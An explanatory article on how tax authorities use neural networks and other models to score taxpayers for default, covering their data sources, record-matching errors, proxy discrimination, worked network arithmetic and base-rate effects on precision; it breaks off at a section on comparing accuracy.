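# Neural networks that flag tax defaulters: data sources, social-environment variables and proxy discrimination

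## What tax default models predict and how agencies use them

Most tax systems rely on people and businesses to report what they earned or sold and to pay what they owe. Tax authorities have enough staff to look closely at only some of them. To decide which ones, many authorities now use statistical models, including neural networks, that score taxpayers by how likely they are to default. A high score can lead to a text message, a phone call, a frozen refund or an audit.

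"Default" here covers three failures: filing a return late or not at all (filing default), not paying tax owed (payment default), and filing and paying on figures that are too low, whether by mistake or on purpose (underreporting). Tax authorities can identify the first two from their own records. Underreporting is the hardest to model because it stays hidden until somebody checks.

### Models, features and labels

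Here, a model is a formula that turns facts about a taxpayer into a numerical risk score. These facts, such as declared income, line of business and days late last year, are called features. *Ethics in AI Use for Tax Administration* (Nezhad Nisi, Daly and Dechesne, 2025) describes two ways to get such a formula. Programmers can write experts' rules into code, which was the older practice, or a computer can work out the formula from past cases, which is machine learning. For the models discussed here, each past case needs a label, the recorded outcome the model should learn to predict, such as "paid late" or "audit found underreporting". During training, the computer adjusts the formula until its output is close to the labels. The agency then applies the formula to taxpayers whose outcome is not yet known.

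A neural network is one kind of formula that a computer can learn this way. *Identifying tax evasion in Mexico with tools from network science* (2021) describes the usual structure, in which an input layer takes in the data, hidden layers combine them using adjustable weights, and an output layer gives the result. Training changes the weights to reduce the error. Most of the alternatives are easier to interpret. Logistic regression adds up the features with one weight each and converts the sum into a probability. A decision tree is a chain of simple questions that an auditor can follow. Boosted trees add up many small trees, which makes them much harder to follow. Nezhad Nisi and colleagues point out that with a deep neural network, it is not clear how the inputs led to the decision.

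A protected characteristic is an attribute on which the law restricts unequal treatment, such as race, ethnic origin, nationality, sex, age or disability. A proxy is a feature that carries information about such an attribute when the attribute is not an input to the model. A postcode can be a proxy for ethnic origin in a city where people of the same origin live close together. So a model can still treat nationalities differently after an agency deletes nationality from its data.

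### A model for each kind of default

A University of Chile thesis, *Modelo de predicción de default tributario de contribuyentes* (2013), uses a single model to predict whether very small and small firms will default on filing or paying value added tax (VAT), the sales tax that businesses collect and pass on. The author knew of no published work on tax default and so adapted credit scoring, the method banks use to judge borrowers. The tax service's database supplied 55 features on each firm's demographics, liquidity, cash movements, size and past behaviour. The model estimated each firm's probability of default for July 2013. The firm's own record with its VAT form was the best predictor. The final model classified 68.8% of cases correctly.

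The usual example of a model that predicts underreporting is Spanish. *Artificial Intelligence in European Union Tax Administrations* (2026), a comparison of the 27 member states, cites 2019 work in which López and colleagues used neural networks to detect personal income tax fraud and put their effectiveness at about 84%. This figure is not comparable with the Chilean 68.8%, because the two models predict different things and labels for underreporting exist only for cases that someone has already examined.

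Some tax default models use protected characteristics directly rather than through proxies. *A Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Tax Payment Arrears* (2026) models default on Lebanese income tax, using forced collection as the label. The model's eight features include the taxpayer's age, gender and marital status, along with the collection office for the taxpayer's address. Age was the third most important predictor, after the amount owed and the category of tax.

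### From a return to a letter or an audit

Suppose the owner of a small café files a VAT return that claims a refund. Computers first compare the figures with data the tax authority already holds. The OECD's *Compliance management* (2025), a survey chapter, reports growing use of such automatic checks and matching. If a figure does not match, the owner may have to spend an evening explaining it and perhaps pay an accountant.

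Tax agencies use risk scores to rank taxpayers for inspection. A taxpayer will probably never see the score, which costs them nothing by itself. *Artificial intelligence usage in EU tax administrations* (2025), a survey from IBFD, a tax research institute in Amsterdam, reports that the Dutch authority gives taxpayers a risk score, sorts them into groups and chooses an audit approach for each group. Steinberg's *Propuesta de uso de un modelo predictivo* (2012) describes Argentina's risk system, which puts taxpayers in five categories from A to E, where E means a high risk of inspection.

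The system flags a taxpayer if the score passes a threshold, which a person has to choose. A lower threshold catches more defaulters but also flags more people who did nothing wrong. Nezhad Nisi and colleagues compare this with cancer screening, where a false alarm is less harmful than a missed case because a further test will clear the patient. They are more concerned about false alarms when the state is using its coercive powers. For example, the authority may freeze the café's refund while it looks into the flag, even though the owner had planned to pay suppliers with that money and nobody has yet found anything wrong with the return.

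An official should then review the case and can drop it, ask for invoices or pass it to an auditor. Each request takes more of the owner's time and keeps the refund frozen for longer. In a full audit, officials go through the books and may charge extra tax and a penalty. If they charge nothing, a compliant owner has still lost days to the process.

If the café had only failed to file or pay, the first response would usually be milder. Türkiye's tax authority texts people who have not paid within five days of the deadline. Japan's has one model that predicts whether a call, a visit or a letter is the best way to contact each taxpayer in arrears, and another that predicts when the person is likely to answer the phone. The OECD reports that the response rate rose by 8.6 percentage points compared with not using AI. *A Novel Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Stacking Classifier to Identify Tax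 Return Defaulters* (Bhargava, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) describes a model built to predict who would miss the next filing date in the Indian state of Telangana, so that the state could email, text or visit the business.

The model assigns a monetary cost to its errors. Wrongly flagging a compliant business costs 150 rupees, which covers the government's spending on the message or call and the staff time behind it, but not the taxpayer's trouble. This omission hardly matters for a text message, but an agency that used the same formula for audits or frozen refunds would be counting the harm to compliant people as zero.

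Businesses that fail to file returns can also lose their tax registration. In Hyderabad, Telangana's capital, officials use AI tools to find businesses that have stopped filing. Deccan Chronicle's *Troop Bazaar tops in GST evasion in Hyderabad* reports 8,200 notices in six months and 22,400 cancelled registrations for the goods and services tax, India's version of VAT. Officials cancelled the registrations because the dealers had filed nothing for six consecutive months, not because of a prediction. Not all non-filers were hiding something. Some small traders were struggling with new compliance rules, and nearly 30% of new entrants did not know the difference between two of the forms.

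### Why agencies want scores

Tax agencies' first argument for these models is that they have too few staff to check most taxpayers, so they need to choose well whom to check. In the OECD's *Tax Administration 2025* (2025), which covers 58 jurisdictions, 60% of administrations report falling staff numbers, and the population per full-time employee grew by around 15% between 2014 and 2023. Steinberg, writing from inside the Argentine agency, notes that opening one investigation means leaving another unopened.

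The OECD reports that unpaid tax rose from €1.5 trillion in 2014 to about €2.7 trillion at the end of 2023, though it fell by around 10% relative to revenue. The Chilean thesis estimates that Chile loses $350 million for each percentage point of VAT evasion. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Slashes VAT Non-Compliance Tracking Time, OECD Official Says* (2026), an OECD adviser says that tax authorities using AI have cut the time they spend tracking unpaid VAT from nine months to three.

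The third argument is that better targeting means fewer needless audits of people who complied. The 2026 comparison of EU states cites a study of Bulgaria by Alexopoulos and colleagues, who found that the revenue agency audited about 15,000 tax returns a month as high risk in 2016 and 2017. Their own model suggested that perhaps 500 of these, and in some cases only 100, were high risk. Auditing only those returns would greatly reduce the agency's work and spare many taxpayers an audit. But the number of unnecessary audits is one model's estimate, which is weaker evidence than a count of audits that found nothing.

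The claim that scoring spares compliant taxpayers from audits is plausible, but so far it has rather thin support. If scoring did this on a large scale, a growing share of audits would probably end in a correction. The OECD's international figures show that this share has stayed about the same since 2014, while AI went from rare to normal in tax administration. This doesn't rule out a benefit, because taxpayers may, for example, have become more honest, leaving less for auditors to find. The OECD leans towards a similar explanation for why audits now bring in less extra tax.

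### How common the models are

The share of tax administrations in the OECD's survey that used AI rose from 9% in 2016 to 29.8% in 2018 and 69.0% in 2023. Another 24.1% were introducing it in 2023. The OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026) adds the two 2023 figures to report that over 90% use AI or are introducing it.

A tax administration that uses AI may have only a chatbot, so figures on specific uses are more informative than overall adoption rates. For 2024, the OECD gives 64.1% for AI in risk assessment and 74.4% for AI in detecting evasion and fraud. These appear to be shares of the 39 administrations that use AI, rather than of all 54 surveyed, because the percentages only correspond to whole numbers of agencies if the base is 39. On that reading, 25 of the 54 use AI to assess risk and 29 use it to detect evasion and fraud, which is about half in each case.

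The agencies supplied the 2024 answers themselves, and nobody validated them, according to the OECD's *Welcome to the tech-enabled tax administration of the future* (2025). Definitions of AI are also loose. The International Growth Centre, a research body that works on developing economies, found that 80% of Commonwealth tax authorities in its survey had deployed AI-based processes or were close to it, but its toolkit counts big data tools and wider data analysis as AI. The toolkit also cites 48.5% for the OECD's worldwide inventory, which extends well beyond the 54.

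Loose definitions probably explain why accounts of how far European tax agencies use AI differ. Tax Journal's *AI in tax administration* reports that every EU member state uses AI in its core compliance work, while the 2026 comparison places most of them at an experimental or pilot stage. Both can be right, because all member states have access to a shared tool that matches transaction data to catch VAT fraud, but a state can have that access without having built its own practice around the tool.

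### Which systems are neural networks

The OECD reports AI adoption as one category that includes machine learning, so its figures don't show what share of agencies use neural networks. Information about the type of model has to come from descriptions of particular systems, mostly in research papers.

The clearest case of a neural network built for an agency is again in Telangana. In *DeepCatch*, Mehta, Visweswara Rao and Kumar (2020) describe a deep neural network that predicts who will file late, and they report cost savings of about 55%. They write that the work "is designed and implemented for" the state's Commercial Taxes Department. This is a stronger statement than most papers make, but it doesn't show whether officials act on the scores every month. The later Telangana model by Bhargava and colleagues feeds the predictions of six models, one of which is a neural network, into a final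 model.

The rest of the evidence comes mostly from academic studies, including those of the Spanish and Mexican networks. *Tax Evasion Risk Management Using a Hybrid Unsupervised Outlier Detection Method* (2021) summarises others that used tax data from Chile and from five Chinese regions. The Lebanese paper lists neural-network studies of payment default among Brazilian corporations, small Estonian firms, listed American companies and local taxpayers in South Korea. Steinberg proposed adding a neural network to Argentina's A-to-E system and worked with 3,547 records on the country's largest taxpayers.

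Researchers who compare several methods often prefer another method to a neural network. The 2013 Chilean thesis tested a neural network but chose logistic regression, because it predicted well and people could interpret it. A second Chilean thesis, *Modelo predictivo del no pago de giros relacionados con el Formulario 29* (2016), predicted which VAT charges would go unpaid and chose a decision tree, also because it was easy to interpret. In Lebanon, a multilayer perceptron, the basic form of neural network, performed worse than boosted trees. *VAT tax gap prediction* (2019) also uses boosted trees, to estimate how much VAT Italian firms leave undeclared.

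The methods behind many systems in daily use are not public. IBFD's account of the Dutch score mentions AI but no particular method. Austria's finance ministry says that it scores taxpayers and selects audits centrally, but the University of Antwerp's *State of use of AI tax systems* calls the ministry's report "particularly vague" about what the algorithms do. *Error 404*, an article on tax enforcement and the EU's AI Act, counts at least 70 AI systems in 18 member states from public data alone, so the real number is presumably higher. Authorities have a legitimate reason for secrecy, since taxpayers who know what triggers a flag can avoid triggering it. But a taxpayer whose refund is frozen may have no way to learn whether a neural network, a decision tree or a twenty-year-old rule flagged the return.

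## The government and third-party records that feed the models

A model can use only the data that the tax agency already holds on a taxpayer or can get from others. The Norwegian Tax Administration's *Privacy policy* lists employers, banks, insurers, kindergartens, voluntary organisations, customs, the immigration directorate and foreign tax authorities among its sources of personal data. The administration holds data on people's citizenship, gender, marital status, children, income, debts, property and defaulted claims.

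The Norwegian list covers everything the administration does, from running the population register to collecting child maintenance, and it doesn't show which records each model uses. An agency may hold a record without using it to score people, and it is usually easier to find out what an agency holds than what its models use.

### The return and the taxpayer's own history

The easiest data to obtain are the figures that taxpayers report themselves. One figure on a return rarely means much alone, so agencies compare it with the others. In its 2025 audit of VAT checks, Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national audit office, lists patterns that one set of rules flags in annual VAT returns, including deductions or imports that are high relative to turnover, and deductions with no turnover at all. A business with far more deductions than sales may be inventing purchases, or it may have just made a large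 legitimate one, such as a delivery van.

Agencies also keep records of each taxpayer's late returns, unpaid bills and past audit findings. Records like these were the best predictor in the 2013 Chilean thesis. Berset, Hussain and Olsen (2017), in *Bruk av datadrevne modeller i Skatteetaten*, describe two Norwegian models. One scores people who owe tax by how likely they are to pay, and the other predicts which businesses will file their VAT returns. During a pilot of the filing model, the share of businesses for which officials had to estimate VAT fell by 16% compared with the period before. The three authors work for the tax administration, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

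Norway's models for detecting underreported VAT are trained on the results of earlier checks, so a new return gets a high score if it resembles returns that officials corrected.

### Employers, banks and public registers

When employers report wages and banks report interest to the tax authority, a worker can hardly hide a salary. In Norway, the tax administration receives these reports before the taxpayer has done anything and uses them to fill in the return. Berset and colleagues put the number of such returns at 4.4 million a year, for employees and pensioners, most of whom change nothing.

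If an employer has already reported an employee's wages, there is little point in predicting whether the employee will understate them. The remaining mistakes are mostly in what people add or change themselves, so the Norwegian model for personal returns looks for errors in deductions.

Banks can report more than interest. Italian banks report each account's balance and the yearly totals paid in and out, which lets the revenue agency look for people whose savings grow faster than their declared income could explain.

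Population registers show who lives where, who is married and who has children. Property registers show who owns each house, and company registers show who sits on each board. The Norwegian Tax Administration names its population, employee and property registers as general sources. It also automatically exchanges statements with other countries about pay, pensions, interest, dividends and royalties, which can reveal some income from abroad.

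Vehicle records indicate wealth rather than income. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the United Kingdom's tax authority, uses a system called Connect to join records from many sources. Momentum Media's *HMRC Connect* gives the example of an analyst who sees a person linked to a family, a company, a trust, bank details and an expensive car. The car alone proves nothing, but the analyst may wonder how somebody with a very low declared income paid for it.

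The United States has no national population register, which makes claims for children harder to check. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has a Dependent Database that combines tax returns with birth records from the Social Security Administration and custody records from the Department of Health and Human Services. If a father claims a child whom a court has placed with the mother, the database can flag his return. These records are indirect evidence, because tax credits for children generally depend on where the child actually lived, and a child can move in with a father or a grandmother without anybody going back to court.

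### Invoices, tills and card takings

A sale between two businesses leaves two records, because the seller owes VAT on it and the buyer usually claims the same VAT back. An agency that holds both can look for claims with no matching sale. *Tax department turns to AI for sharper scrutiny, compliance* (Mondal, 2026) reports that Indian officials now analyse income tax returns, goods and services tax (GST) returns, electronic invoices, e-way bills (electronic documents that businesses need for moving goods), registrations and past behaviour together. If a trader claims tax back on a lorryload of steel, there should be an invoice for the steel and an e-way bill for its transport.

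India had more than 16.5 million GST taxpayers in May 2026. The Business Intelligence and Fraud Analytics system uses the all-India GST database to report risks and exceptions, and another platform flags fake registrations and suspicious chains of tax credits. The state of Maharashtra has its own data warehouse for choosing audits. Mondal's account is based on interviews with officials and accountants, some of whom sell advice on getting through audits. Parts of it describe what AI could do rather than what it does, including the claim that officials could join GST, income tax and customs data into a wider financial profile of each taxpayer.

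Sales to consumers are harder to trace, because the customer doesn't claim anything back and has no reason to keep the receipt. To track them, Italy makes shops send their daily takings to the revenue agency electronically. *Fighting crime with better data* (Civil Service Quarterly, 2015) describes how HMRC, the United Kingdom's tax authority, gets data from merchant acquirers, the companies that process card payments for shops. Staff use the data to find "ghosts", who pay no tax at all, and "moonlighters", who declare only some of their income.

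Suppose the café from the previous section took £90,000 by card last year and declared sales of £60,000. HMRC can find the discrepancy by comparing the two figures, without a neural network. Card data are even more useful for a café that never registered, because the first card payment shows roughly when it started trading. John Groves of HMRC's Hidden Economy team told the magazine that such dates had always been difficult to establish. HMRC can't use card data to check a café that takes only cash.

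### Travel, spending and the web

Customs agencies record what a business imports, which officials can compare with the sales it reports. Border agencies record when people leave and re-enter the country, which matters because tax and benefits often depend on where somebody lives.

Data on what a person spent are more intrusive and harder to interpret than merchant acquirers' data on what a shop took. For years, Indian banks have had to report customers who paid credit card bills of a million rupees or more in a year. Italy's *redditometro* estimates income from spending, on the reasoning that a person who declares €10,000 and spends €60,000 must have another source of money. That source may be undeclared income, but it can equally be a student's parents or a widow's savings. The method is unpopular, and the Italian government suspended it within days of reviving it in May 2024.

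Tax agencies have also begun to use online posts and aerial photographs. France's finance act for 2020 allowed the tax and customs authorities to automatically collect public posts on online platforms, at first as a three-year trial. The French tax administration has also run image recognition on aerial photographs, and by 2022 it had found more than 20,000 undeclared swimming pools in nine *départements*. A pool raises the property tax on a house, so a photograph of an undeclared pool is close to proof of underpaid tax. A holiday photo on social media is much weaker evidence, because it doesn't show who paid for the trip or what year it took place.

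GHLD's *Connect boosts HMRC compliance yield*, an accountants' newsletter, reports HMRC's assurance that it does not use Connect to read emails or browser histories or to monitor social media. Ross Martin's *HMRC's big data system bags £4.6bn extra* reports that HMRC uses AI to monitor social media posts in criminal investigations of suspected tax evaders. Both accounts are second-hand, but they are compatible because the assurance covers only Connect.

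### How Connect joins the records

Connect is the best-known system for combining such sources. HMRC developed it with the defence company BAE Systems and introduced it in 2010. It maps relationships between people, businesses and assets across many datasets, which used to take analysts weeks, according to Civil Service Quarterly. According to GHLD, 4,300 staff can use Connect, and it supported 540,000 cases in 2024/25, helping to bring in £4.6 billion.

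If all that money came from those cases, they averaged about £8,500 each. But the total doesn't show what Connect added, because HMRC would have opened some of the cases anyway. It also doesn't show how many of the 540,000 cases involved someone who had paid the right amount.

HMRC has wide powers to collect data. *CH28160*, a page of its internal manual, explains that staff gather information about groups of people in bulk for risk analysis. HMRC may generally use information it holds for one function for any other. So a record that a company hands over for one reason can later help HMRC select the company's customers or suppliers for an unrelated check.

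Outsiders can't easily find out how Connect turns these records into a list of people to investigate. HMRC has withheld the section on Connect in another manual page, *Systems and processes*, under exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. Ian Robotham, a tax expert at the law firm Pinsent Masons, believes that HMRC now uses AI on Connect's data to produce target lists of businesses and individuals. He is well placed to see which clients receive letters, but this doesn't show him how the model works. HMRC has also confirmed a partnership with the American data company Palantir to analyse its data.

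### From 500 variables to 30 in Norway

The Norwegian Data Protection Authority's *Artificial intelligence and privacy* (2018), citing a 2016 newsletter from Norway's tax administration, describes how the administration developed a model to select which tax returns to check for errors or evasion. Its staff tested about 500 variables covering each taxpayer's demographics, life history and tax return items, and used 30 of them in the final model.

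The model's 30 variables included deductions in the current and previous year, income, assets, individual items on the return, and age. Most of these have an obvious connection with mistakes on a tax return. Age is a protected characteristic, and the model used it directly. The published list is partial, so it doesn't show whether gender, marital status or citizenship were among the 30.

*Variabelreduksjon* (Jullum, 2021), a statistician's talk to the tax administration, sets out the reasons for discarding 470 variables that had already been collected. A model with fewer variables is more stable, easier to interpret and less likely to treat chance patterns in the training data as general rules. It also intrudes less on privacy, and staff have fewer data sources to keep clean and fewer gaps to fill. The drawback is some loss of accuracy, since machine learning methods often predict best when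 they have every variable.

Choosing the variables is a hard problem in itself. Each one can be in or out, so *p* variables give 2<sup>*p*</sup> possible models, and for 500 variables that is a number with 151 digits. Nobody can try them all. A common shortcut is to begin with every variable, remove the one whose loss does the least harm, and repeat until removing another makes the model worse. "Worse" needs a definition that takes account of length, because an extra variable almost always improves the fit to past cases a little. Jullum gives two:

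AIC = 2 log *L* − 2*p*

BIC = 2 log *L* − *p* log *n*

Here *L* measures how well the model fits the past cases, *n* is the number of cases, and a higher result is better. AIC subtracts 2 points for each variable. BIC's penalty grows with the number of cases and would be about 15 points per variable for 4.4 million returns, so it leads to much shorter lists of variables.

Jullum also describes Boruta, a method that makes a shuffled copy of every variable. Shuffling the ages, for example, gives each taxpayer somebody else's age, which should be useless for prediction. Boruta keeps a real variable only if it is more important to the model than all the shuffled copies in, say, 95% of runs.

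These are standard methods, and the talk came years after the administration had chosen its 30 variables. The data protection authority did not know how the staff had chosen them, but it still praised the result as an example of data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should use no more personal data than it needs. That seems fair for the finished model, but the staff had to process all 500 variables to learn which 30 they needed, so taxpayers benefited only after the experiment was over.

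Even with a short list, the scores were hard to explain. The tax administration told the authority that its staff don't necessarily know why a taxpayer ranks as high risk, because the ranking comes from a complex combination of data.

A version of the 30-variable model is probably still in use. The National Audit Office of Norway's *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government* (2024) examined four AI projects, one of them at the tax administration. The full Norwegian text, Riksrevisjonen's *Kunstig intelligens*, identifies that project as the "deductions model", first used in 2014. It appears to be a later version of the earlier model, since both select personal returns for checks and rely on deductions. The figure of 30 is a decade old, so the current model may well use a different number of variables.

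The auditors found that the model had made checks more accurate and more profitable. Staff had tested whether it worked equally well for different types of deduction, but not for different groups of people. It therefore isn't known whether the model, which uses age, makes more mistakes about older or younger people. The auditors ran no technical tests, and they stressed that missing documentation is not evidence of discrimination.

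The administration has since set a higher standard in its AI policy. Skatteetaten (2023) requires data that are as complete, relevant and up to date as possible for their purpose, and measures to prevent, detect and correct bias. When the auditors visited, the staff had only begun to work out what these requirements meant for the deductions model.

### How records get matched, and mismatched

Before a model can use a bank's report, a computer has to match it to the right person. This is easy if all of a person's records carry the same identification number. Without one, the computer compares names, birth dates and addresses, gives points for each agreement and accepts a match if the total is high enough. Setting the required total too low joins records that belong to different people, especially people with common names, but setting it high misses many true matches.

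If the computer attaches a stranger's wages to your file, you appear to have hidden a salary. If it fails to attach your own employer's report, the tax you say your employer deducted seems unsupported. Even if only one report in a thousand went to the wrong file, and each of Norway's 4.4 million employees and pensioners had just one report, 4,400 files would contain a stranger's data.

A personal number helps only if the agency gives the right number to the right person. Norway gives foreigners who stay for less than six months a temporary one, called a D-number. A Riksrevisjonen report counted 350,000 temporary residents in 2014, or 8.3% of all taxpayers. Skatteetaten's *Årsrapport 2015*, the tax administration's annual report, acknowledged that many D-numbers had been issued without a satisfactory identity check. Someone who stays longer and gets a permanent number can also end up with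 a separate history under each number. The register may have improved since then, but recent arrivals were the people most exposed to such errors.

If a taxpayer's address is out of date, the agency's letters go to a home the taxpayer has left. The agency gets no answer and may treat the silence as a refusal to cooperate.

A model can't calculate with a blank, so when a record is missing, programmers either fill in a typical value or let the model treat "missing" as a fact about the taxpayer. If they do the second, the model can learn to rate people with gaps in their records as risky, whatever the reason for the gap.

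Norway's VAT system uses fixed rules to stop refund claims. In 2023 and 2024, it stopped claims 2,139 times because the business had no bank account number on file, and 2,674 times because the account was foreign. Riksrevisjonen found that officials opened a check in 10% of the first group and 5% of the second. They would presumably have checked more often if a missing account number were strong evidence of fraud. But the low rates don't show that the unchecked claims were all honest. Officials had little time for each case, and in a sample of 52 dismissed flags from across all the system's rules, they had left no explanation for 46.

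A taxpayer can also be flagged because of someone else's record. Mondal reports that automated systems in India flag businesses that claimed tax credits on purchases from a supplier who later lost its registration or failed to pay its own tax. Some of these buyers are part of a fraud, but others bought real goods from a firm that later went out of business.

In 2025 the UK tax authority, HMRC, which also pays child benefit, stopped payments to about 23,500 families because Home Office travel records suggested that they had left the country for good. Many had only been on holiday. Some families from Northern Ireland had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, so the UK records showed a departure but no return. Others had booked a flight and never taken it. HMRC had dropped a check against payroll records that would have shown that many of the parents were still working in the UK.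 It apologised and restored the check. The case involved a benefit rather than a tax, but the same error could occur in any model that treats a missing record as evidence of an event.

Errors can also make a flag disappear. In one case that Riksrevisjonen examined, the Norwegian system selected a VAT refund claim of 296,371 kroner for an official to review, then automatically closed the task and paid the refund. The tax administration attributed this to a technical fault and agreed that an official should have seen the claim.

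Norwegians have a right to get wrong data corrected, but if the mistake came from an employer or a bank, the tax administration sends them back to whoever supplied the data. That works well enough when the employer is helpful, but less well for someone who left the job after a quarrel or whose employer no longer exists.

### Who has a thick file

The tax authority has many records on a nurse with a mortgage and two children in kindergarten. The hospital reports her pay, the bank reports her interest and debt, the kindergarten reports her fees, and the population register lists her family. The authority may have almost no records on a man who repairs cars for cash behind his house. He has never filed a tax return, so a model that scores returns can't give him a high score.

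Most new data sources add detail about people the agency already knows about, so more data doesn't automatically help it find those who hide the most. Card payment records exposed some of HMRC's "ghosts" (people unknown to the tax authority), but only those who accepted cards.

This has some advantages for the nurse. Since others report her income, she has little to get wrong, and if the model flags her, she can probably clear things up with documents the agency already has. Having few records is a bigger problem for an honest person. Someone who arrived in the country last year, works three short jobs and has just opened a bank account may have data that resembles that of someone with something to hide.

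Officials can sometimes make up for gaps in the records. In 2024, Norwegian VAT checks that staff chose on their own judgement found errors 75% of the time, compared with 51% for checks from a list drawn up mainly by machine learning models. In 2017, Berset and colleagues had reported that a pilot model beat the traditional approach by eight percentage points. The results are compatible because the pilot replaced crude filters, while the later models were compared with experienced staff who could pick the cases they felt sure about. The tax administration calls the risk assessments behind its models immature. Its staff seem to agree, since they checked only 15.5% of the returns on the list in 2023 and 2024.

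## How a neural network turns a taxpayer's records into a score

After an agency matches its records, it represents each taxpayer as a row of numbers, one for each feature. A multilayer perceptron turns that row into a score between 0 and 1. You can do the arithmetic for a small network by hand, and larger networks just do more of the same arithmetic.

### From a row of numbers to a probability

Suppose a network scores VAT returns for underreporting using two features: how many days late the business filed last year and its costs as a share of sales. The café from the earlier examples filed 20 days late and had costs of 70% of sales.

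The two features first need a common scale, because training works badly when one feature runs into the millions and another stays below 1. The usual method is to subtract the average for all taxpayers and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread. If businesses file 8 days late on average, with a standard deviation of 12 days, the café's scaled lateness is (20 − 8) / 12 = 1. If costs average 60% of sales, with a standard deviation of 20 points, its scaled costs are 0.5. Amounts of money often need an extra step, because a few taxpayers owe far more than the rest. In *Corporate Tax Arrears Prediction Based on Monthly Time Series of Tax Arrears*, a master's thesis on Estonian firms, Siimon (2020) takes logarithms of the amounts before scaling them.

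The scaled features then go to the hidden layer. Each unit in this layer multiplies every feature by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant called a bias. It then applies a nonlinear function, called an activation function, to the total. Without this step, the network would reduce to a single weighted sum and could do no more than logistic regression. A common activation function is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which converts any number to one between −1 and 1. Another is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged.

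The output unit takes a weighted sum of the hidden units' results and uses the sigmoid function *S* to turn it into a probability. With one hidden layer, the formula is:

*p* = *S*(*b* + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *v*<sub>*j*</sub> tanh(*c*<sub>*j*</sub> + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*ji*</sub> *x*<sub>*i*</sub>)), where *S*(*a*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*</sup>)

Here *x* stands for the scaled features, *w* and *v* for the weights, and *c* and *b* for the biases. The result, *p*, is the risk score. With two hidden units and some invented weights, the café's score works out like this:

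- Hidden unit 1: −0.5 + (1 × 1) + (1 × 0.5) = 1.0, and tanh(1.0) = 0.762
- Hidden unit 2: 0.1 − (0.5 × 1) + (1.2 × 0.5) = 0.2, and tanh(0.2) = 0.197
- Output: −1.5 + (1.5 × 0.762) + (1 × 0.197) = −0.160, and *S*(−0.160) = 0.46

The network puts the chance that the café underreported at 46%. An agency with a threshold of 50% would leave it alone.

### How training finds the weights

Training usually starts from random weights, but the café's invented ones will do here. Say an audit later found that the café had underreported, so its label *y* is 1. The computer measures the error with a loss function, usually cross-entropy:

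*L* = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

For the café, the loss is −ln 0.46, or 0.78. A score of 0.99 would have given a loss of 0.01, and a score of 0.01 a loss of 4.6, so the loss is largest when the network is confident and wrong.

Backpropagation then calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It starts at the output, where the error is *p* − *y* = 0.46 − 1 = −0.54. Multiplying this by the first hidden unit's result, 0.762, gives −0.41. Because this is negative, raising that unit's output weight would reduce the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the weight goes up from 1.5 to 1.541. The computer passes the error back through the output weights and adjusts the hidden layer in the same way. For example, the first unit's weight for lateness rises from 1 to 1.034. After one adjustment to all nine weights and biases, the café's score rises from 46% to 52%.

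Training repeats this over thousands or millions of returns, usually several times each. A network can memorise chance patterns in its training cases, so researchers hold some cases back and test the finished network on them.

The choice of which cases to hold back for testing affects how far the results can be trusted. Siimon trained on outcomes up to 2017 and tested on 2018, which resembles real use, since an agency has to predict a period it hasn't seen yet. Chan, Tan and Tagkopoulos (2022), in *Audit lead selection and yield prediction from historical tax data*, studied Californian restaurants that had each filed many returns. They put all of a restaurant's returns in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the network could have done well on the test by recognising restaurants it had seen in training.

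### Two million Spanish tax returns

*Tax Fraud Detection through Neural Networks* (Pérez López, Delgado Rodríguez and de Lucas Santos, 2019), the Spanish study of income tax fraud mentioned earlier, is a good full-size example because it includes both the network's weights and its test results. The study used a sample of about two million personal returns for 2014, with 70% used to train the network and the other 30% to test it.

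The features came from items on the return, such as wages, rental income, deductions and tax due. Many of these items rise and fall together, so the researchers first condensed them into 11 components, each a weighted combination of related items. The first component covers 17 items on earnings, tax bases and amounts of tax, while the seventh covers only income from economic activities. Together, the components keep about 85% of the variation in the original items.

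The components feed a single hidden layer of seven tanh units. The network has two outputs, fraud and no fraud, and the softmax function makes them add up to 1. With two outcomes, softmax is equivalent to the sigmoid above. The network has 100 weights and biases, which is very few for a model trained on more than a million cases.

On the test returns, it did as follows:

| | Network predicted no fraud | Network predicted fraud |
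|---|---|---|
| Label: no fraud | 188,867 | 26,963 |
| Label: fraud | 64,279 | 297,411 |

The network classified 84.2% of the returns correctly. It caught 82.2% of the fraud cases (its recall) and flagged 12.5% of the compliant filers (its false positive rate). Its accuracy was the same on the training returns, so it had not simply memorised them.

All these figures depend on the threshold, unlike the area under the curve, which was 0.918. That value means the network would score a randomly chosen fraud case higher than a randomly chosen compliant return about 92% of the time.

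These results are good, but the labels are a serious problem. For confidentiality, the fraud labels "follow the actual pattern without coinciding exactly with the concrete data", so an inspector did not necessarily find fraud on a return labelled as fraudulent. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers produced the labels. If they came from a rule applied to the figures on the return, the network could score well by learning that rule, without detecting evasion.

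The sample is also odd because about 63% of the returns have a fraud label, although according to the same paper far more taxpayers comply than evade. The 84% therefore shows that a small network can reproduce these labels from return items, but it is much weaker evidence that the network would find real Spanish tax evaders.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Precision is the share of flagged taxpayers who are in default. In the Spanish test, it was 92% (297,411 out of 324,374). An agency can expect nine out of ten flags to be correct only where most taxpayers are in default.

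If 5% of 100,000 filers default and the network flags defaulters and compliant filers at the same rates as before, it flags 4,110 of the 5,000 defaulters (82.2%) and 11,875 of the 95,000 compliant filers (12.5%). Only about 26% of the 15,985 people flagged are in default, because compliant filers outnumber defaulters 19 to 1.

In general, if a share *d* of taxpayers default, and the model has recall *r* and false positive rate *f*:

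precision = *rd* / (*rd* + *f*(1 − *d*))

If only 1% of filers default, precision falls to about 6%.

Accuracy does not show how many flags are wrong. In the example with 5% defaulters, a model that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate. The network is right about 87% of filers, which is better than in the Spanish test, even though roughly three out of four of its flags are wrong.

The calculation assumes that the two rates would hold in a different population, and they might not. Raising the threshold would normally improve precision but miss more defaulters. Pérez López and colleagues suggest inspecting everyone above a chosen probability, or a sample of them if inspectors are short of time. Sampling would reduce the number of compliant people inspected, but not their share of all those inspected.

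### Comparing the accuracy of different networks

An accuracy figure means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of a much simpler method. The simplest is to predict the more common outcome for every taxpayer.

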